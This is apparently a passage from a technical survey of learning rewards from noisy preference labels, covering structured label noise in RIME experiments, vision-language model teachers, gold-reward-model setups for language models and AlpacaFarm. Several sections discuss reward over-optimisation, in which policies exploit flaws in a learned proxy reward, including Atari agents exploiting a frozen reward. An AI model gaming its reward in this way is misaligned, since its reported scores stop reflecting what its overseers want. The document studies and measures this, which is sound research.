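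If errors cluster on certain pairs, the error rate alone doesn't determine how much harm they do. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

### Eight ways to place the same number of errors

They describe a noisy teacher by a function $N$, the probability that the teacher reverses the right answer on a given pair:

$$P_{\text{noisy}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = (1-N)\,P_{\text{oracle}}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + N\,P_{\text{oracle}}(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)$$

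If $N$ is the same for every pair, this is the Mistake teacher, and the errors are uniform noise. If $N$ varies with the contents of the clips, the errors are feature-dependent noise. Li and colleagues define these kinds:

- Distance noise flips the pairs whose clips are most alike. The program writes each clip as one long list of its states and actions (1,150 numbers on Cheetah) and measures the straight-line distance $d$ between the lists. One possible formula is $N = \min(1, 1/d^2)$. In the experiments, the researchers instead picked a threshold that gave the desired share of errors.
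- VAE noise does the same with compressed clips. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to squeeze data into fewer numbers and rebuild it, reduces each clip to between 128 and 512 numbers.
- Magnitude noise flips pairs that differ widely in one physical quantity. On the movement tasks this is the torque at the joints, because strong torques can make movement look unstable and hard to judge. On the robot arm it is the displacement of the gripper.
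- Margin noise flips the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar totals. $N$ is 1 if $|\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0)|$ is below a threshold and 0 otherwise.
- Hybrid noise gives each pair the score $\alpha s_f + (1-\alpha) s_u$, where $s_f$ comes from distance, VAE or magnitude noise and $s_u$ from margin noise. The three versions are distance hybrid, VAE hybrid and magnitude hybrid.
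- Adversarial noise flips the pairs on which the wrong answer would have the lowest loss under the current reward model. Li and colleagues designed it to get past RIME, which trusts labels with a low loss. It requires access to the true labels, so they call it purely hypothetical.

In a batch of 100 pairs with an error rate of 10%, margin noise flips the labels of the ten pairs with the smallest learned gaps. All ten labels are wrong, whereas a person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess and get about five right. Li and colleagues argue that pairs that are hard for the reward model are often hard for people too. That is doubtful early in training, when the model's predictions are uncertain for nearly every pair, including some that any viewer could judge easily.

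Their formula for magnitude noise also has a problem. With $\Delta$ as the first clip's average torque minus the second's, and $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, it is

$$N = s\big(\beta \log(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

Here β is a scaling constant. If β and $\Delta$ are both 1, $N$ is 0.67, but showing the same clips in the opposite order gives 0.33. The values for the two orders always add up to 1, so with random ordering the average is one half for every pair, however different the torques. The formula therefore contradicts both the paper's assumption that order doesn't matter and its description of the experiments, in which the flips fall on pairs with large differences.

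### Results with RIME

Li and colleagues trained RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, running each combination five times. They repeated most of the tests on Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. The table gives the average return on the movement tasks at two of the error rates.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
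|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Distance | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| VAE | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

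Across all eight kinds of noise and four error rates, structured errors gave a lower average than uniform ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah, 24 on Quadruped and only 11 on Walker. The hybrids were usually the most harmful. On Cheetah with 40% errors, RIME scored 309 with uniform noise, 270 with distance noise and 0.04 with the distance hybrid.

On the robot arm, the difference was larger. Excluding magnitude noise, which was often milder than uniform noise, structured errors gave a lower return than uniform noise in 45 of 48 comparisons. On Button Press with 30% errors, RIME's return was 2,782 with uniform noise and 865 with margin noise, a difference far too large to attribute to variation between runs.

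### Why the position of an error matters

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of a clip's features, written $\phi$. One label then changes the weights by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\phi(\text{winner}) - \phi(\text{loser})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model had given to the label. If two clips are nearly identical, their features almost cancel, and the label barely changes the reward whether it is right or wrong. For example, if $p$ is one half for two pairs, and the clips differ in speed by 0.02 in one pair and by 1 in the other, the second label changes the weight on speed 50 times as much. Similar clips also tend to have similar true rewards, so swapping them does little damage to the ranking.

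Two clips with a small gap in learned reward, by contrast, may look nothing alike. The model may not have learned yet how to weigh a fast stumble against a slow, steady walk. A label on such a pair is especially informative, but a wrong label pushes the reward in the wrong direction, and a large difference in the clips' features makes that push larger.

RIME's filter also lets these errors through. With its final threshold on Walker, it keeps a wrong label if the learned gap favors the correct clip by less than about 0.5. Uniform noise flips many labels on pairs with wide gaps, where the filter can catch them, while margin noise flips labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps. As the model changes, different pairs come to have the smallest gaps, so the errors fall on different pairs.

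The same reasoning explains why adversarial noise resembles margin noise. If the model ranks every pair correctly, the wrong answers with the lowest loss are on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and margin noise flips those same pairs. Li and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.57) between the effects of the two kinds of noise.

The results for distance noise only partly fit this explanation. On Walker, distance noise was much milder than uniform noise at 30% and 40% errors. On Cheetah it was about as harmful as uniform noise, and on Button Press and Hammer it was worse at every error rate. Small differences in position can matter more on the arm, where a few millimetres may decide whether the gripper has pressed the button. VAE noise gave a lower average than distance noise in only 5 of 12 comparisons on the movement tasks, although Li and colleagues thought that clips with similar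 encodings might differ more in reward than clips with similar raw data.

Researchers can compensate for a teacher's errors if they know which kind of pair it gets wrong. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues down-weighted or discarded labels on the most similar pairs. This consistently improved on plain RIME when they also knew the error rate and kept the matching share of labels. Without knowing the rate, they kept only the less similar half of the pairs, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

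### Does structure harm the learner or the filter?

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which filters labels. Their results with PEBBLE suggest that, on the robot arm, structured noise mainly harms the filter. The table gives the average return with 30% errors.

| Noise | Button Press, RIME | Button Press, PEBBLE | Hammer, RIME | Hammer, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,782 | 259 | 2,391 | 437 |
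| Distance | 1,306 | 744 | 851 | 599 |
| Distance hybrid | 1,124 | 513 | 821 | 1,584 |
| Magnitude | 3,477 | 290 | 1,477 | 646 |
| Margin | 865 | 518 | 860 | 878 |

With uniform noise, RIME did far better than PEBBLE. Most kinds of structured noise greatly reduced RIME's return, but PEBBLE did better with every kind than with uniform noise. Across the three arm tasks and four error rates, the four kinds of structured noise gave a lower average than uniform noise in 37 of 48 comparisons for RIME and 12 of 48 for PEBBLE. On the movement tasks, the counts were similar, at 29 of 48 for RIME and 27 of 48 for PEBBLE.

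Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but they don't define this measure precisely. In their published averages, another method finished higher than RIME in 81% of cases on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped.

These percentages also include uniform noise, the kind RIME was built for. On the movement tasks, another method beat RIME in 6 of 12 cases with uniform noise (50%) and in 45 of 84 with structured noise (54%). The comparison therefore shows that RIME is less dependable than its original tests suggested, but it doesn't show that structured errors are the reason.

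SURF often did worst. On Cheetah with 10% or 20% errors, it had the lowest average with every kind of noise. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels SURF generates amplify the teacher's errors. SURF had the highest average on Quadruped with distance-hybrid noise at 20% to 40% errors, but its scores there were between 111 and 266, and a robot that only stands upright scores 500.

### Tuned hybrids and an unexplained gap on Walker

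The results may overstate the harm from the magnitude hybrid, because Li and colleagues tried several values of its weight α and chose one for each task and error rate. On Cheetah, α was 0.9 at 10% errors and 0.1 at 40%, while on Walker it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. They call the chosen values optimal without giving the criterion. If they chose the value with the lowest return, chance alone would make this noise look worse. With five runs per setting and a standard deviation of 150, the lowest of five equally harmful settings would come out about 80 points below their true average. The distance and VAE hybrids used α = 0.5 at every error rate, but Li and colleagues also call that value optimal, so the same problem may affect them.

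The spread between runs is wide enough to explain many of the smaller differences. On Cheetah with 10% errors, RIME scored 652 ± 84 with uniform noise and 550 ± 222 with margin noise, a gap of about one standard error. The counts of wins and losses also overstate the evidence, because all eight kinds of noise are compared with the same uniform baseline. If the five baseline runs scored high by chance, all eight would look harmful.

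Li and colleagues' Walker baseline seems too low. With 30% uniform errors, RIME scored 363 ± 177 in their runs and 741 ± 139 in the original paper by Cheng and colleagues. Both studies used 1,000 labels at this error rate, in sessions of 100, after 9,000 steps of exploration, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the gap. With 40% errors and 1,000 labels, the scores were 120 and 498, respectively. With five runs in each study, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

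The two studies' results differ mostly for RIME on Walker. RIME's scores roughly agree on Quadruped with 30% errors (313 and 301) and on Cheetah with 40% errors (309 and 247). PEBBLE's scores on Walker with 30% errors (535 and 431) also roughly agree, given the wide spread.

This affects the main exception in the results, which is that structured noise was mild on Walker. Cheng and colleagues' uniform-noise scores at 20%, 30% and 40% errors are higher than every structured-noise score that Li and colleagues report at those rates. If the original scores are the better baseline, structured noise was worse than uniform noise on Walker too. The comparison is inconclusive because the scores come from two different set-ups, but it makes Walker weak evidence that structured errors are mild.

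### When the learner asks about the hardest pairs

As with Stoc, the error rate of any teacher that errs mostly on close pairs depends on which pairs the learner queries. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues analysed learners that query the pairs on which their reward models disagree most, assuming that each model estimates a clip's true return with the same amount of random error. Under this assumption, the models' predicted preferences vary most when the two returns are close, so the learner tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest.

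They built a simulated teacher whose errors depend on the clips. It compares the returns of the full runs the two clips come from, and answers at random if the returns differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average return. With that fraction at 0.3, they counted how many queries the teacher could answer without guessing when queries were chosen by disagreement and when they were chosen by their own method, which favours clips from clearly different behaviours. Half of the random answers are wrong, so each error rate in the table is half the share of queries answered at random.

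| Task | Distinguishable, disagreement | Wrong labels | Distinguishable, S-EPOA | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 33% | 34% | 48% | 26% |
| Walker-run | 24% | 38% | 46% | 27% |
| Quadruped-walk | 36% | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Quadruped-run | 25% | 37% | 29% | 36% |

The same teacher therefore gives 38% or 27% wrong labels on Walker-run, depending on which clips the learner asks it to compare. In a test with this teacher, increasing the number of labels from 500 to 10,000 raised scores only from 404 to 468 for SURF and from 444 to 569 for S-EPOA.

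The difference was even larger in a similar comparison with human labellers. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues trained agents on fixed recordings of Walker with 100 human labels per run. The labellers agreed with the true reward on 67% of pairs chosen by disagreement and 87% of pairs that the new method predicted would be easy to tell apart. The resulting agents scored 266 and 421, respectively. In simulation, however, choosing only the pairs that looked clearest made results worse, probably because the queries became too similar.

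### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model is a language model that can also interpret images. It can compare two pictures of a robot far more cheaply than a person can, and its mistakes depend on what the pictures show rather than on a programmed rule.

Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, as teachers on two tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and in Soccer, a robot arm must move a ball into a goal. The model first described two images and then chose the one closer to the task's goal. If it answered that it was unsure, the program discarded the pair. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on labels flipped at random at each model's error rate.

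| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got almost half of the CartPole comparisons wrong, yet the agent trained on its labels learned the task, while training on labels flipped at random at the same rate failed completely. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. If the errors had been random, 1,000 of its labels would have been worth only about 7 clean ones. But if, for example, nine pairs in ten were so alike that the model guessed, and it judged the rest correctly, its error rate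 would be 45%, and every 1,000 labels would still include 100 correct answers about clear differences.

The pattern reversed at lower error rates, where agents trained by the two larger models scored worse on CartPole than those trained with random flips. Li and colleagues ran each of the larger models only once, so these differences may be due to chance, as may their observation that the smallest model led to the fastest learning.

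The agent did not learn to play Soccer from any model's labels, or from labels flipped at random at the models' error rates. Some of the models' errors again involved similar images. Others came from misreading the scene, as when a model described a ball already in the goal as out of view. Such an error reverses a large difference in reward, so it can do much more harm than a wrong guess about two similar poles.

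Other studies also find that the accuracy of these teachers varies by task. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), whose method of questioning Li and colleagues adapted, sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in task progress. Its model gave more correct than incorrect labels on every task, and the labels were accurate enough to train good agents. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, while GPT-4.1-nano was noticeably less accurate on most. A smaller open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, reached 90% on two tasks, milking a cow and shearing a sheep in a virtual world, but the open models were not reliable across all tasks. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Newer models may well do better.

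Sometimes a label is wrong only under one reading of the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that one image may show better control of an object while the other shows the object closer to its goal, so the right answer depends on which matters more. To measure the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the vision language model with a program of fixed accuracy on a task in which a robot arm opens a door. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, but even inaccurate labels gave better results than no labels. This test was less demanding than PEBBLE's because the agent also received a true reward and the labels only supplied extra guidance.

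These models may also pick a clip when they should decline to answer. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that they are often overconfident, so its instructions allow "uncertain" as an answer. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses a model for coarse judgements of whole runs and asks people about the uncertain cases. This saves human labels if people can tell those clips apart, but if the clips are nearly identical, people will struggle too and their answers will add little to the reward.

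## Simulated annotators for language models

Researchers run the same experiment on language models. The policy takes a prompt and returns a response, and in each query the simulated annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt. No formula measures the quality of a response, so a large reward model already trained on human preferences, called the gold reward model, supplies the true reward.

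### A reward model as the oracle

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design:

1. The policy, already fine-tuned on example answers, writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the program labels the higher-scoring one as better.
3. The program fits a smaller reward model, the proxy, to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.
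4. An optimisation method looks for responses that the proxy scores highly.
5. The gold model scores those responses.

The simplest method for step 4 is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The main alternative is PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that retrains the policy, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

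Several differences from the control tasks affect how much a wrong label matters. The proxy starts as a pretrained language model, whereas PEBBLE's reward network starts from random weights. Most experiments also collect all labels before the policy changes, which prevents a wrong label from affecting later queries but leaves no later labels to correct the proxy. Finally, the gold model can be wrong, whereas the control tasks compute reward from a formula, such as one for walking speed.

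### How much wrong labels lower the scores

Recent studies mostly flip labels in existing human preference datasets. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table gives average win rates over ten runs on the Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback datasets. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beats a reference response. The last row gives the value of the labels under the (1 − 2ε)² rule.

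| | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Value of the labels | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The accuracy of separate reward models also declines slowly as labels get noisier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters and replaced some of its labels with random ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. Since half of random labels are right, about 12.5% and 25% of the labels were wrong in the last two cases.

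PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press, by contrast, collapsed at a 20% error rate. One reason for the difference is the number of labels. The full HH training set has 160,800 pairs, which at a 40% error rate would still be equivalent to about 6,400 clean ones. Training also makes few passes over the labels, often only one, which limits memorisation. A language model that learned nothing from the labels would still write fluent answers, so its win rate cannot fall as far as a robot's success rate.

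Labels can be noisy even when an experiment adds no flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH's labels are noisy. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH labels that its reward model disagreed with, and DPO then produced a better policy. Reversing suspicious labels, as RIME does on control tasks, can evidently work for language models too.

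The 39% estimate is hard to reconcile with the win rates above. With 39% errors, the full HH set would be equivalent to about 7,800 clean labels, and flipping 40% of its labels would reduce that to about 310. Either pretrained models can reach a win rate near 80% with that little preference data, or the estimate is too high or includes disagreements that aren't random errors.

Earlier studies found larger losses. In *ROPO* (2024), DPO's win rate fell by as much as 14.4% with 20% of labels flipped. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the error rate by ten points lowered performance by less than ten points when the rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. RIME's scores on Walker also fell steeply as the error rate approached 50%.

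The robust DPO correction did well on film reviews but made almost no difference on HH. In *On Symmetric Losses*, it scored 79.7 with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 79.6 for plain DPO.

Other experiments use a program to check each answer instead of a learned reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks and corrupted the checker's verdicts. The model's score fell by 2.0 points at 30% noise, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and by 8.4 points at 40%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20% to 30% noise and no safe noise level. The two results are compatible despite the papers' titles, because a real loss of about two points can still be tolerable.

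### Accuracy, margins and the position of errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the full HH set with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped. At 10% swaps, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16% swaps for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu interprets this as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy.

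However, a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a worse reward. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. With 16% of labels swapped, that response wins 77% of the time in the training data, and the correct fit is a gap of 1.2. Shrinking every gap this way leaves the ranking intact, and best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking.

Changes in the ranking are better evidence of damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on unswapped labels. This rose to 20% of pairs with 30% of labels swapped and 44% with half swapped. Some of these reversals probably come from random variation between training runs.

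Wu also used the models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, although every proxy's own score kept rising with the number of responses. The gold model was the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the test measures agreement with that model, including its errors.

As on the control tasks, it matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the widest reward gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. The smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs when the widest-gap pairs were swapped and on 40% when the narrowest-gap pairs were, nearly as many as with completely random labels. Margin noise harmed RIME on the robot arm in a similar way. Both tests exaggerate people's errors, since they make every label on a close pair wrong.

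Errors on close pairs can also be nearly harmless. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a method that learns from comparisons on Lunar Lander. Its return was 262 with clean labels. With about 25% of labels flipped, its return was 258 when the flips fell on near-ties and 70 when they were independent of the pair. Neither kind of flip affected a version that also estimated future reward. These were near-ties in true reward, whereas Wu's narrow gaps were in learned reward.

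Errors that follow a simple rule can do more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH and measured how often it ranked pairs correctly. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3% with 10% random flips, but to 51.7% when the flips depended on response length. Dr.DPO, a version designed to tolerate noise, fell to 44.9% with 40% length-dependent flips, which is worse than guessing. Length is easy for a model to detect, so it can learn the teacher's mistake as a rule. *Impact of Preference Noise* had found no significant difference between three kinds of noise at the same rate, but the newer results make that hard to accept as a general finding.

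### How many gold labels a proxy needs

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the number of labels. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs without random errors, and the researchers kept 10% of these for testing.

With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more labels improved all of them, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Repeating the same labels did not help. Training once on 2,000 labels gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same labels gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different labels gave 0.655.

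On control tasks, 700 oracle labels were enough for Christiano and colleagues' agents to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. A gait depends on a few speeds and angles, while the prompts here cover many kinds of writing. The threshold of 2,000 labels is not universal, though. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted their finding that larger proxies need about as many labels as smaller ones to start learning.

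They also measured over-optimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β (unrelated to the rationality constant) measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving β would double the peak score. More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy.

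Ibarz and colleagues saw the same failure when Atari agents exploited a frozen reward, and new labels help here too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. After the first round, the policy's gold score eventually fell below zero as PPO continued. When each round's training restarted from the original policy, the gold score by the fourth round stayed positive even far from that starting point.

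Training the proxy on all the labels so far worked best, but a proxy trained on only the 1,000 newest labels still did much better than the first proxy. The benefit therefore came partly from labelling the policy's current behaviour, as it did on control tasks. Gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

Restarting from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. On control tasks, however, agents that restart training with an already learned reward often do worse. A restarted language model avoids this problem because it can already write sensible answers, and the first round of labels covers those answers.

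### Making the simulated annotators disagree

People are less consistent than a gold model, which always gives the same answer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a more human-like teacher from 13 simulated annotators, each a language model with its own instructions. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. For training, AlpacaFarm also replaced half of the answers with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of all answers and halved the labelling cost. A thousand labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

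Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human and 68% for a single GPT-4 prompt. But GPT-4 was too consistent to imitate people. When the same item was labeled repeatedly, one label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4, 35% for people and 43% for the pool with flips.

This consistency changed the outcome of training. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, policies improved at first, then got worse as optimisation continued. With GPT-4's labels they kept improving, which made best-of-1,024 sampling wrongly appear much better than PPO. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused over-optimisation. The flips contributed more to over-optimisation than the variety of annotators did.

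Flipping 25% of the labels on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 prompts reduces their value to that of 2,500 unflipped labels under the (1 − 2ε)² rule. Gao and colleagues found that using fewer labels also increases over-optimisation, so the flips may have increased it simply by reducing the effective number of labels. Training on 2,500 unflipped labels would test this.

The noisy pool was the more realistic teacher, but it produced worse policies. Human judges preferred a PPO policy's responses to Davinci003's 43% of the time when the policy was trained on the noisy pool's labels, 50% when it was trained on GPT-4's labels and 55% when it was trained on human labels. Before any of this training, the figure was 44%. The noisy pool was still useful for comparing methods, because it ranked eleven systems in almost the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.98). However, only some of the eleven learned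 from the labels, and the correlation was 0.94 when the ready-made models were excluded.

### Several reward models trained on the same wrong labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label response pairs for 46,000 prompts, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, including any flipped ones. The proxies differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of the training data.

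The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose four proxies give a response 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.5. The first response ranks higher under the mean, at 3 against 2.5. The second ranks higher under the lowest score, at 2.5 against 2, and under the variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, at 2.5 against 1.

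With best-of-12,500 sampling and proxies of 44 million parameters, combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. With flipped labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two methods avoided it. The gain for individual answers was smaller than these percentages suggest. With 25% flips, the response chosen using the variance penalty beat a single proxy's choice only 58% of the time. With larger proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, this rose to 74%.

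With PPO, using the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it entirely also required a small penalty on the policy's movement. A single proxy required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. The results held with 35% of labels flipped.

RUNE, the control method that did poorly with wrong labels, does the opposite and rewards the agent for seeking out disagreement. This makes sense when the teacher can label the new behaviour. Coste and colleagues' proxies get no further labels, so disagreement is only a sign that a high score may be wrong.

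### More labels, better labels or repeated labels

Adding labels doesn't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set and gained almost nothing, while adding pairs checked by people and models steadily improved the reward model. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Similarly, ten times as many labels barely helped RIME on Walker at a 40% error rate.

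Under the rule, a fixed budget of answers is worth more when each answer covers a different pair than when several people answer the same query. Suppose the budget covers 12,000 answers with an error rate of 25%. One answer on each of 12,000 pairs is worth 3,000 clean labels. Three answers on each of 4,000 pairs, settled by majority vote, reduce the error rate to 15.6% but are worth only about 1,900. Even at a 40% error rate, single answers are worth 480 clean labels and majority votes 350. Voting could still be better if the model memorises errors instead of averaging them out.

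Direct tests of this choice on reward models are hard to find. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) studied a related problem, deciding which of two text generators is better. Asking one worker per comparison required less labelling than taking majority votes.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers pairs in which the preferred response is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce and a smaller N with more pairs when labels are cheap. But it underestimates how many comparisons a larger N requires. It gives the number as log₂ N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament among eight candidates has three rounds but requires seven comparisons.

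*Reviving The Classics* (2025) found that choosing which pairs to label by a statistical design criterion worked better and more consistently than the alternatives. Labelling in small batches and retraining often also helped, whereas changing the labelling schedule made little difference in B-Pref.

### When the gold model is wrong

One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten responses, the proxy ranked the right answer, a sponge, highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100, the proxy ranked a tornado highest, and the gold model scored it at −0.34, a drop that looks like ordinary over-optimisation. Among 30,000, the proxy ranked a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, so the experiment's own measure rated a wrong answer above the right one.

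A higher gold score shows only that the policy better meets the gold model's criteria. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model both score long answers too highly, for example, a policy can exploit the shared error without lowering its gold score.

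The most accurate model available may not be the best teacher. *AIR* (2025) compared a specialised reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with a general language model that scored 84.0. Policies trained on the general model's labels did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

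## Simulated teachers compared with real people

On language tasks, AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators ranked eleven systems in almost the same order as human judges. There is less evidence from control tasks. A typical study trains the same learner twice, once on human labels and once on scripted ones, and compares the two agents' scores, usually measured by the true reward. This favours the scripted labels, which are computed from that reward, while a person has to work out the goal from a few sentences of instructions.

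### The first paired runs

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight robot tasks with 700 human labels per task, and on seven Atari games with 5,500 human labels per game. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and they often only matched agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels.

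The (1 − 2ε)² rule converts these ratios into error rates. A label worth half an oracle label corresponds to a Mistake teacher with ε = 0.15, and one worth 60% corresponds to ε = 0.11. B-Pref's choice of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the total loss in label value from using people. However, wrong answers may account for only part of that loss. Christiano and colleagues also suspected two problems that the Mistake teacher doesn't simulate. Contractors who shared a run may have judged by different standards, and they may have worked at uneven rates, so that many labels covered the same narrow stretch of training.

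The ratios are rough because each human result is a single run, while the oracle results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, gave the labels for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The researchers also removed the penalty for strong joint torques from the true rewards, because a viewer can't see torque. With the original rewards, people would probably have agreed with the oracle less often.

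Human labels did better than the alternatives on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. For Ant, a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This helped more than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score or from an oracle that reads the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Human labels did worse on Q\*bert, where the agent trained on them never got past the first level. The researchers thought that short clips of this game might be confusing to judge.

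### When people teach a different reward

Ibarz and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from a simulated teacher on nine Atari games, giving the agent expert demonstrations in both cases. Human labels led to a better agent only in Beamrider. They led to a clearly worse agent in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and made little difference in most of the other games.

Human labels can be worse because people make mistakes or because they want something other than a high score. The contractors made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs, and in the test described earlier, errors at that rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes alone therefore don't explain the results in Breakout and Pong, and a Mistake teacher with the measured human error rate would not have predicted them.

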